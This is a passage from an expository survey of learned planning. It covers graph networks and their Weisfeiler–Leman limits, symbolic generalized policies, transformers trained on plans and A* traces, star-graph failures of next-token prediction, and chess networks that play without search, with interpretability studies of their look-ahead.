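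Replacing the sum with a weighted average, in which the network learned to ignore irrelevant squares, raised coverage to 96%. The values were still correct only up to a distance of 16, the longest in training (between opposite corners of a nine-by-nine grid), and stayed at 16 for anything farther. Doubling the number of layers made no difference, so the cause was probably the range of values seen in training, not how far messages could travel.

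The number of possible actions also makes search harder. The largest Childsnack instance has 46.7 million possible first actions, and GSP's network would have to add an object for each one. On smaller instances, the search often explores no unnecessary actions. In Blocksworld problems that both GSP and the FF heuristic solved, GSP explored 29 actions on average to find plans of 29 steps.

Some researchers constrain the heuristic's values directly. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) describes a learned heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost, so A* is guaranteed to return a shortest plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) gets the same guarantee from heuristics that a language model writes and proves correct, but it solved only 53 of the 595 benchmark problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain. These heuristics can still fall far below the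 true cost, so the guarantee doesn't by itself make search fast.

### Two triangles and a hexagon

Message passing has a second limit, which more training cannot remove. It cannot distinguish six identical points joined as two separate triangles from six joined as one hexagon.

| Point | Neighbours in the two triangles | Neighbours in the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, F |
| B | A, C | A, C |
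| C | A, B | B, D |
| D | E, F | C, E |
| E | D, F | D, F |
| F | D, E | A, E |

All points start with the same list of numbers. In the first round, each point in either figure receives two identical messages, so all the lists change in the same way and remain identical. The same happens in every later round. At the end, the network has six identical lists for each figure, so it must give the same output for both.

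Mathematicians call this procedure colour refinement, or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test, and message passing cannot distinguish anything that the test does not. Geffner and Bonet relate this to logic, in that the properties such a network can use are those expressible with two variables and counting. These include "this point has at least five red neighbours" but not "two of this point's neighbours are joined to each other", which needs a third variable.

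Delivery problems can have the same structure. Suppose there are two cities, with one package in each. In the first problem, each package's destination is in its own city, and in the second, it is in the other city. In the first problem, each package forms a closed loop with its location, the city and its destination. In the second, both packages lie on a single loop twice as long. Leaving the vehicles aside, every object has the same kinds of neighbours in both problems, so the network cannot distinguish them, even though trucks alone can solve the first and the second requires a plane.

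In Logistics, a domain of this type, an early relational network solved 60% of test instances. Adding atoms that state the missing connections raised this to 100%. A more general remedy is to store numbers for pairs of objects. Geffner and Bonet report that such a network raised coverage from 50% to 100% on another set of Logistics problems and from 45% to 70% in Rovers. In Gripper, an easy domain about carrying balls between rooms, coverage fell from 100% to 61%. The network must also store many more numbers, since the 596 objects in the largest Rovers test instance make about 355,000 pairs.

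Aichmüller and colleagues blame this limit for GSP's low scores in Rovers and Satellite, but it is probably only part of the reason. The FF heuristic does not have this limit, yet it solved only 31% of Rovers instances in the same search program, so the search budget must matter too.

The problem can occur even when coverage in training is high. Hesse points out that an irrelevant detail, such as a box in a far corner, can make two otherwise indistinguishable states look different. The network can then memorise the right answer for each training instance without learning a rule that works on new ones.

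### Where no simple policy exists

Sokoban would be hard even for a network that could tell all states apart, because the game is PSPACE-complete and planning researchers do not expect any compact policy to choose correctly in every level. GSP solved 14% of the problems greedily, and these were short, with plans averaging 18 steps. A learned heuristic is more useful here than a policy, and coverage was more than twice as high with search.

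Other domains, such as Logistics and Grid (which has locked doors and keys), have a simple general policy but no simple *optimal* one. This is a problem for methods like GSP, whose training targets move towards the length of the shortest plan. The network may end up approximating a complicated function when a simple, suboptimal policy would have solved every instance.

Something like this may have happened in the Spanner domain, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects single-use spanners, and tightens nuts at the end. Picking up every spanner always works but wastes steps. GSP's training in this domain was unstable, and Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that attempts to find shorter plans kept disrupting this strategy. The version they selected still solved every test instance.

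### Policies that come with proofs

For domains with a simple policy, there are symbolic methods whose results people can read and sometimes prove correct. Geffner and Bonet's policies consist of rules about a few numerical features. One policy collects all the rewards on a grid, using the number of rewards left, *r*, and the distance to the nearest one, *d*:

- If *r* > 0 and *d* > 0, move so that *d* decreases.
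- If *r* > 0 and *d* = 0, pick up the reward, so that *r* decreases.

The distance can increase again only after a pickup, and the number of rewards never increases, so the policy cannot loop forever. It works on grids of any size, including those in the first section where graph networks failed because the rewards were too far away.

The learning program chooses features from a large automatically generated pool, and the most recent version considers only combinations that guarantee termination. If the resulting policy still reaches a dead end or a state that no rule covers, the program adds an example and tries again. This worked in 21 domains or simplified versions of domains. For a version of Blocksworld, it took three and a half hours and produced 24 rules. It failed in 14 others, including Rovers, Satellite and full Logistics, mostly because the pool lacked the features needed to express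 the policy, which is much the same obstacle that graph networks face.

*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents Moose, a program that solves each training problem one goal at a time, works backwards through the plan to find which facts mattered, and replaces the objects with variables. In one example, a robot brings a cake from the backyard to the kitchen. Moose ignores the dog that is also in the kitchen and produces a rule that a robot holding any object away from its destination should move there and put it down.

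Moose took between nine seconds and nine minutes to learn its rules for each domain. In eight classical domains and four with numerical quantities, every training run solved every test problem, except in Logistics, where two of the five runs each missed one. LAMA and the other planners in the comparison solved over 20% fewer problems. The domains included Rovers and Transport, but without the route-finding that makes them harder, so the results are not comparable with GSP's.

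Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough training problems, Moose solves every problem in a domain where a planner can achieve the goals one at a time in any order, each within a fixed number of steps. The number of training problems required may be exponential in the size of the domain description. They also tested whether goals can be achieved one at a time in any order, using problems from 38 competition domains. Solving the goals one by one in a random order gave a valid plan in about half of the cases where the procedure finished.

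Blocksworld does not meet the condition. If the goal is a on b and b on c, stacking a on b first means taking a off again to move b. GSP's network found a policy for such problems without being told the right order, but the evidence that this policy works in general is a test on 90 instances.

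## Transformers trained to imitate plans and search traces

A transformer can write a plan one word at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. It learns by imitating a large set of solved problems and doesn't need a graph of objects. This works well in many domains when the test problems resemble the training problems. It mostly fails on larger problems, and on one very simple kind of graph it fails even when the test problems are the same size as the training problems.

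### Writing a plan word by word

Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models*, trained a transformer called PlanGPT from scratch on classical planning problems, with a separate model for each domain. The model receives the starting state and the goal as a string of *tokens*, each of which names a predicate, an action or an object. Suppose that truck 5 and package 1 are at location 1, and the package should be at location 2. The correct output is twelve tokens followed by an end marker:

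*load truck5 pkg1 loc1, move truck5 loc1 loc2, unload truck5 pkg1 loc2*

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the correct token gets probability *p*, the training error is −log *p*. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. This is called *teacher forcing*. In use, it sees only the tokens it has already written.

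Each model has about 83 million parameters and was trained on 63,000 problems, each with up to four plans from LPG, a conventional planner. Most problems have many valid plans, so a model can produce tokens that differ from the training plan and still solve the problem. Rossetti and colleagues therefore stopped training when the share of valid plans stopped rising, rather than when the average error stopped falling. With ten sampled plans per problem, this raised coverage in Satellite from 81% to 90%.

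Coverage was above 90% in seven of the eight domains and 77% in Logistics, where the models often tried to load a package onto a truck that was somewhere else. These figures may be too high. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, found considerable overlap between PlanGPT's training and test problems.

PlanGPT's vocabulary limits the number of objects, and nothing guarantees that its plans are valid. *Learning general policies for planning through GPT models* (Rossetti, 2025) later added a validator that discards invalid partial plans during generation, and used LPG to repair faulty plans.

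### PlanGPT against a classical planner

*A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) tested PlanGPT on competition problems from seven domains, with one plan per problem, and compared it with Fast Downward, a classical planner that needs no training. Fast Downward returns the first plan it finds in greedy mode, but with A* it looks for a shortest plan, which is much harder.

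| Domain | PlanGPT | Fast Downward, greedy | Fast Downward, A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Floortile | 97% | 34% | 7% |
| Zenotravel (flying passengers) | 90% | 100% | 61% |
| Depot (trucks and stacked crates) | 85% | 80% | 30% |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| Satellite | 60% | 100% | 41% |
| Logistics | 43% | 100% | 71% |
| Average | 79% | 88% | 46% |

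PlanGPT's average depends heavily on Floortile, whose many dead ends are hard for classical planners. Without that domain, PlanGPT averages 76% and the greedy planner 97%. PlanGPT found shorter plans than the greedy planner in Blocksworld, but the greedy planner was usually faster, even excluding PlanGPT's training time. Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is no better than greedy search. That seems fair overall, though Floortile is an exception.

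### Imitating the steps of A*

PlanGPT has to choose its first action without writing down any intermediate work. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the steps of an A* search before giving the plan. For a maze, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the square with coordinates (0, 1) to the list of candidates, with 1 step taken so far and an estimated 2 still to go. A "close" line with the same numbers records that the search has picked this square to continue from.

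These traces include every wrong turn, so they make the output 10 to 100 times longer. Even so, with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the smallest model trained on traces (15 million parameters) did better than much larger models trained on plans alone. For over 90% of test mazes, models reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without a mistake. For a trace of 2,000 tokens, that requires an error rate of about one token in 19,000.

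The researchers then trained a model to produce shorter search traces. A* had broken ties at random when generating the training data, so the model could write many different traces for one puzzle. For each training puzzle, they sampled 32 traces and replaced the original with the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original. They trained the model further on the new set and repeated the process twice. The resulting model is called Searchformer.

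| Model, on seven-by-seven Sokoban with two boxes | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| A* traces | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| A* traces | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Searchformer, third round | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |

On puzzles that Searchformer solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. Shorter traces do not make it a faster planner, because every token takes a full pass through the network, while a step of A* is a few simple operations. The scoring was also lenient, since a model got 64 attempts at each puzzle, and there were only 200 test puzzles.

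Lehnert and colleagues did not test any model outside its training sizes. They tried several maze sizes, but trained and tested each model on mazes of the same size, and they matched the lengths of the test traces to those of the training traces. They also left out Sokoban puzzles with traces of more than 10,000 tokens. The results therefore show that a transformer can imitate search on new problems of a familiar size, but not whether it can do so on larger ones.

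Shorter traces are not always easier to learn. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), transformers trained on shortest-path problems predicted the next token more confidently after learning from inefficient traces than from efficient ones.

### The star graph

Teacher forcing can also teach a shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a graph in which several separate arms lead out from a starting point. Here is one with two arms:

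*5 → 1 → 6 → 9*

*5 → 3 → 8 → 2*

The model receives the six links in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (9). It has to write the path 5, 1, 6, 9.

| Next token | Correct tokens already visible | Links leading on from the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 → 1 and 5 → 3 |
| 6 | 5, 1 | 1 → 6 |
| 9 | 5, 1, 6 | 6 → 9 |

After the first step, the model can find the one link that starts at the last visible point and copy its other end, without looking at the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, and the easy way to make it is to trace the path backwards, from 9 to 6 to 1.

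The later tokens could have helped the model learn this, since 6 is the halfway result of the backward trace. But once the model has learned to copy them, their training error is close to zero and it learns nothing more from them. It can then learn only from the first token, and a model that gets one backward step right and the next one wrong predicts that token no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of combinations a learner must try grows exponentially with the length of the path.

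They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With *d* arms, accuracy was about 1/*d*, the same as picking an arm at random. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as the copying rule predicts. Models trained to write the path backwards did far better, so the architecture did not cause the failure.

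Searchformer's traces avoid this problem because every token follows from the text before it. This may partly explain why they were easier to learn than plans without traces.

### Predicting more than one token

If the problem comes from models seeing earlier tokens of the answer, hiding those tokens might help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced them with blanks, which worked on some of the easier graphs. On most others, the models could not even fit the training data.

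A smaller change is to train the model to predict the next two tokens at every position, though it still generates one at a time when used. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) tests this on graphs with two arms of five points. Accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 training examples, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data.

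They worked out the reason using a simplified two-layer transformer and a path of three points. At the first step, the second of the two tokens to predict is the goal, which is already in the input. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to look at the goal. The second layer can then find the point that links to the goal, which is the correct first step.

Two-token training has benefits beyond hiding the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also tested it on trees that branch at every point, where copying cannot work. Ordinary training improved with more data on these trees, but two-token training was still better in most settings. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87%.

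Multi-token training is less reliable on bigger graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it failed on star graphs with five arms of length five, and that only a model trained to predict the order in which tokens will appear solved the task perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that learns to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every star graph tested. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that on random graphs with 300 points, two-token training did worse than ordinary training (about 50% against 56%) until researchers made the network wider.

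### Learning to search as graphs grow

Transformers can learn the first step without these remedies if they have the right training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output only the next point on a path to the goal, so there were no later tokens to copy. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from a wrong one.

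In random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and a model trained on them did badly when the lookahead was five. The researchers then generated graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and rules of thumb were no use. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these graphs was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. The short searches probably helped it learn the long ones, whereas every graph in one of Bachmann and Nagarajan's training sets had the same depth.

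Saparov and colleagues altered parts of the network's computation and found evidence of a method they call path merging. In this method, the network stores a list for each point of the points reachable from it, and each layer joins lists together. On the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the list for point 1 at first contains only 2. One layer adds the list for 2, which contains 3. The next layer adds the list for 3, which by then contains 4 and 5. The distance covered can double with every layer.

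A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. It had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so it didn't have to merge the longest lists available during training. For much the same reason, the Sokoban network's kernels were too weak for long paths.

With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the chance that a model learned the task also fell towards zero as the maximum graph size grew. Making the models larger didn't reliably reduce the number of examples they needed. Writing out a search step by step made the task easier, but those models also did worse as graphs grew. All the models were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

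### Forty thousand versions of one problem

Another difficulty for PlanGPT is that, unlike a graph network, it reads object names as tokens. If two blocks swap names throughout a problem, its input changes and it has to produce a different output.

With *n* interchangeable objects and *n* names, there are *n*! ways to assign the names. Eight blocks give 40,320 versions of one problem. If the vocabulary has *V* names, the number is *V*!/(*V* − *n*)!, which is about five billion for eight blocks and 20 names. The facts describing a state can also come in any order. PlanGPT was trained with shuffled names, so it had to learn from examples that names are arbitrary.

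Fritzsche and colleagues built this into the training objective. They make two copies of each problem with different names and run both through the network. Training then minimises

*L = L_pred + L_att + L_hid*

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second penalises differences in attention (how strongly each token draws on each other token) between the two copies. The third penalises differences in only part of the internal activations, so the model can use the rest to track which name is which, as it must to write the plan.

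They also made each fact a single token and removed the position labels that tell a transformer where each token stands, so the order of facts cannot affect the result. The plan-writing model has 16 million parameters, compared with 117 million for their version of PlanGPT.

Both models were trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. With its best decoding method in each domain, the new model solved 79% of the larger problems in Gripper, 64% in VisitAll (visiting every square of a grid) and 13% in Blocksworld. PlanGPT solved 2% in VisitAll and none in the other domains. This was a harsh test for PlanGPT, which was designed to be trained on far more problems.

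Results depended strongly on the decoding method. In Gripper, the new model solved none of the larger problems when it wrote the whole plan unaided, and 15% when a program blocked illegal actions. It reached 79% only when the program also carried out each action and gave the model the resulting state as a new problem. In Blocksworld, the same procedure lowered the share of problems solved from 13% to zero. Fritzsche and colleagues also found that the renaming terms helped most in a second model, which estimates distance to the goal, so much of the plan-writing model's gain may come from the new architecture.

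Neither model solved any of the larger Logistics problems. At familiar sizes, though, object names may help in this domain. In a comparison by Rossetti and colleagues, PlanGPT scored 77% on Logistics and an earlier graph network scored 22%. Names identify each object, which could help a transformer distinguish delivery problems that message passing cannot tell apart. The two networks were trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

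### Predicting the next state instead of the next action

A model that outputs only actions has to track their effects internally, and over a long plan its estimate of the current state can drift from the true state. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next state on a good plan, then looked for an action that leads to that state.

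They describe each state *s* with WL features, the pattern counts from the previous section. This list of counts, φ(*s*), ignores object names and has the same length for any number of objects. The model predicts a change Δ to the list, and the program picks the legal action that leads to the state whose features are closest to φ(*s*) + Δ.

After the arm lifts the top block of the three-block tower from the previous section, one block is on the table, one is in the arm and one is on another block. An invented description with only these three counts would be (1, 1, 1). If the model predicts a change of (0.9, −0.9, 0.1), the target is (1.9, 0.1, 1.1). Putting the held block on the table would give (2, 0, 1), at a distance of 0.17 from the target, while putting it back on the tower would give (1, 0, 2), at a distance of 1.28. The program therefore puts it on the table. Because the program carries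 out every action with the true rules, small prediction errors do not build up.

Gupta and colleagues used the same problems as Fritzsche and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison on the larger ones.

| Domain | Size in training | Size in test | PlanGPT | Symmetry-aware | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| VisitAll | 1–16 squares | 24–121 squares | 2% | 64% | 100% |
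| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 0% | 79% | 42% |
| Logistics | 1–5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gain in Blocksworld came from training on only nine problems, without the additional examples Fritzsche and colleagues generated from their training problems. However, the test set had just 20 problems, so a 50% score means the model solved ten. The Gripper figure is uncertain because the paper also gives 25% for what appears to be the same model.

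Different models produced these results. Boosted decision trees were best in Blocksworld and VisitAll, and a recurrent network with 1.6 million parameters was best in Gripper. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the symmetry-aware transformer has 25 to 35 million parameters, but Fritzsche and colleagues list 16 million. By that count, the new models are still about ten times smaller, rather than 30.

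It is less clear that the improvement came from predicting states. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the pattern counts with a fixed slot for each object, the same method solved none of the larger problems in Blocksworld or Gripper and at most 16% in VisitAll, so the way the state was described was essential. They did not train an action predictor on the same pattern counts, which would have separated the effect of the description from the effect of predicting states. Their program also tries every legal action using the true rules, which is more help than the transformers had.

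## Chess networks that play without search

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines a huge number of continuations before it moves. Researchers have trained networks that imitate such engines without examining any continuations. Unlike PlanGPT, these networks choose one move at a time and receive the new position before choosing the next. The best of them play online at about the level of a human master. On boards unlike those in training, they still make legal moves almost every time, but they often choose worse ones.

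### Training on an engine's judgements

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of the program about 24 years.

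Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score *c* into an estimated chance of winning:

*win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))*

A lead of one pawn corresponds to a win probability of 59%, and a lead of five pawns to 86%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins. Their network reads a position and one candidate move, both as text, and outputs a probability for each bin. Training rewards it for putting probability on the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate or on the bins next to it. To play, a program uses the network as a value function and acts greedily, running it once for every legal move, typically about 30 times, and picking the move with the highest average prediction.

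A simpler method is to train the network to output only Stockfish's top move. With the same amount of training data, a small network trained this way was about 250 rating points weaker than one trained on values, probably because the top move alone gives no information about how good the other moves were.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, trains its policy network to predict each move's share of the visits in a search, which visits promising moves more often. If 420 of 600 visits go to one move, 150 to a second and 30 to a third, the training target is 70%, 25% and 5%. Once trained, the network can choose a move in one run, without a search.

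### Playing strength and harder puzzles

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64% and a lead of 400 points about 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks in one tournament. The paper's own network, now part of Leela, is a transformer that treats each square as a token. An added component uses the geometry of the position to adjust which squares exchange information.

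| Network | Parameters | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one run per move | 191 million | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, one run per legal move | 191 million | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | 270 million | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, smallest | 9 million | 2044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |

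Ruoss and colleagues describe their largest network as playing at grandmaster level because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, though it reached only 2299 against other programs there. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

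The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in the original tests. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Stockfish did best across the range of difficulty, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and the network nearly matched AlphaZero.

Most of those puzzles are too easy to separate the best networks. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on larger sets. It solved 93.9% of a general sample but only 60.0% of puzzles rated 2400 or more, and it did worse when checkmate was more moves away.

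| Checkmate in | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Implied accuracy on the first move | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 75% |

The second row roughly estimates the success rate on the first move alone. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move and a reply, so the estimate for mate in five is 58.0% divided by 77.2%. The positions reached this way may be easier or harder than the average mate in four. Still, the decline looks too steep to come only from having more chances to make a mistake, so the first move itself seems to get harder to find.

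### Repetitions and unfinished wins

Some failures follow from the network's inputs and training targets. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network of Ruoss and colleagues receives only the current position, so it cannot detect repetitions and can draw a game it is winning by repeating moves.

The network can also fail to finish a won game. The researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in 20 fall in the same bin. By the formula above, a lead of more than about 13 pawns also falls in that bin. When several moves are in the top bin, the network may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose. In one game against a person, the smallest network passed over a mate in three and played a move that led to mate in five.

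The researchers added a workaround for each problem. A program gave any move that would complete a threefold repetition a 50% chance of winning. When the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed with those scores, Stockfish chose among them. The Lichess ratings therefore probably reflect a little help from Stockfish's search at the end of won games.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

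A network could play this well by recognising patterns in the current position or by working out some of the moves ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This network also has a separate list of activations for each square, so they could examine the squares where later moves would land.

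In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight does not go there.

The researchers tested this with a causal intervention called *activation patching*. They altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network rated the solution lower. They ran the network on the original and altered boards, copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and let the original run continue. To look beyond simple pattern recognition, they chose alterations that strongly affected this network but hardly affected a weaker one.

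In the tenth layer, patching the third move's destination had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, would on average reduce 50% only to 37%.

They then traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head (a component that passes information between squares) often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that single connection to zero had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Blocking these heads from carrying information away from the third move's destination had an effect at least as large in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.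 This suggests the network uses them to compute what the piece would do on its new square.

A probe predicted the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth). Patching the destination squares of these moves also affected the first move, though the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than on a random network. The opponent's replies could also be read from the network, but patching their squares showed no significant direct effect.

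The head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from later moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, wherever in the sequence this happens. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism for different distances instead of learning a separate rule for each.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This result is closer to search, in the sense used for Sokoban, than anything in the original study, which followed only one line. It suggests later moves in both lines influence the choice, but it doesn't show that the network assigns each line a value and compares them. Cruz says the tests cannot distinguish true planning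 from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar signs in the newer network that Miłosz and colleagues tested. They split its computation into simpler features, traced which ones affected each candidate move, and found largely separate pathways for different moves.

### Which positions the evidence covers

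Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded those that the main network failed to solve. They also discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

The selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

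This is a reasonable way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it cannot show how often the network uses it. Most positions in a game have several acceptable moves and no forced sequence, and in those the network may rely mainly on general patterns. The researchers do not claim otherwise. The study also left out the puzzles the network failed, so it could not show whether look-ahead had failed in them.

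### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied those failures in the same network. They switched off the contributions of later layers to see which move the network would choose at each stage. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer, but the final output was wrong. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of the earlier study.

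Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and attention tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The difference was in how the last layers ranked the moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one.

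To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved.

The last layers are still useful in ordinary games. Switching off the final layer lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670. Puzzles are unusual because the winning move is often a sacrifice, whereas in most positions a sacrifice loses a piece for nothing.

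Training on puzzles alone involves a similar trade-off. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer network this way, its score on the general puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points. Training it through games against itself, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated highly, raised the puzzle score to 94.9% without weakening its play. The puzzles it newly solved were mostly ones the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the original network's failures, the solution was its second choice.

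Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than an immediate checkmate (28.8%). They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of White's own pawns. Such mistakes must be rare, since the network solves 99.9% of mates in one.

### Boards that only promotion can produce

All these puzzles come from ordinary games. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) instead tests a network on a kind of position excluded from its training data. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, so a player can end up with three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions made up 0.43% of the training data of Ruoss and colleagues. Mészáros and colleagues removed them and trained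 a new 270-million-parameter network on the rest.

The researchers trained this network only on Stockfish's top moves, which is the weaker of the methods described above, and it plays much worse than the original. It solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish. It was not restricted to legal moves, so the researchers could also measure how well it followed the rules.

Besides boards with promoted pieces, the tests included starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces under certain restrictions, and shuffled positions that break those restrictions. The most extreme boards contain the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights.

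| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
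| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network follows the rules well even on boards that could not have appeared in its training data. One reason may be that most rules are local. A knight moves the same way whether the board has two knights or 15, and a rook needs only a clear line. The errors fit this explanation, since all four illegal moves on the puzzles with promoted pieces involved a pinned piece, one that must stay where it is to shield the king. Recognising that such a move is illegal requires relating three pieces that may be far apart. The network usually did this correctly, as a pinned piece was on the board in 342 cases.

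A network that rarely plays illegal moves can still play one in many of its games. In complete games of Chess960, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves by the network would be about 23%.

### When many moves win

Agreement with Stockfish measures move quality well only when one move is clearly best. If ten moves win equally easily, Stockfish still ranks one first, so a perfect player who chose among the ten at random would match it only 10% of the time.

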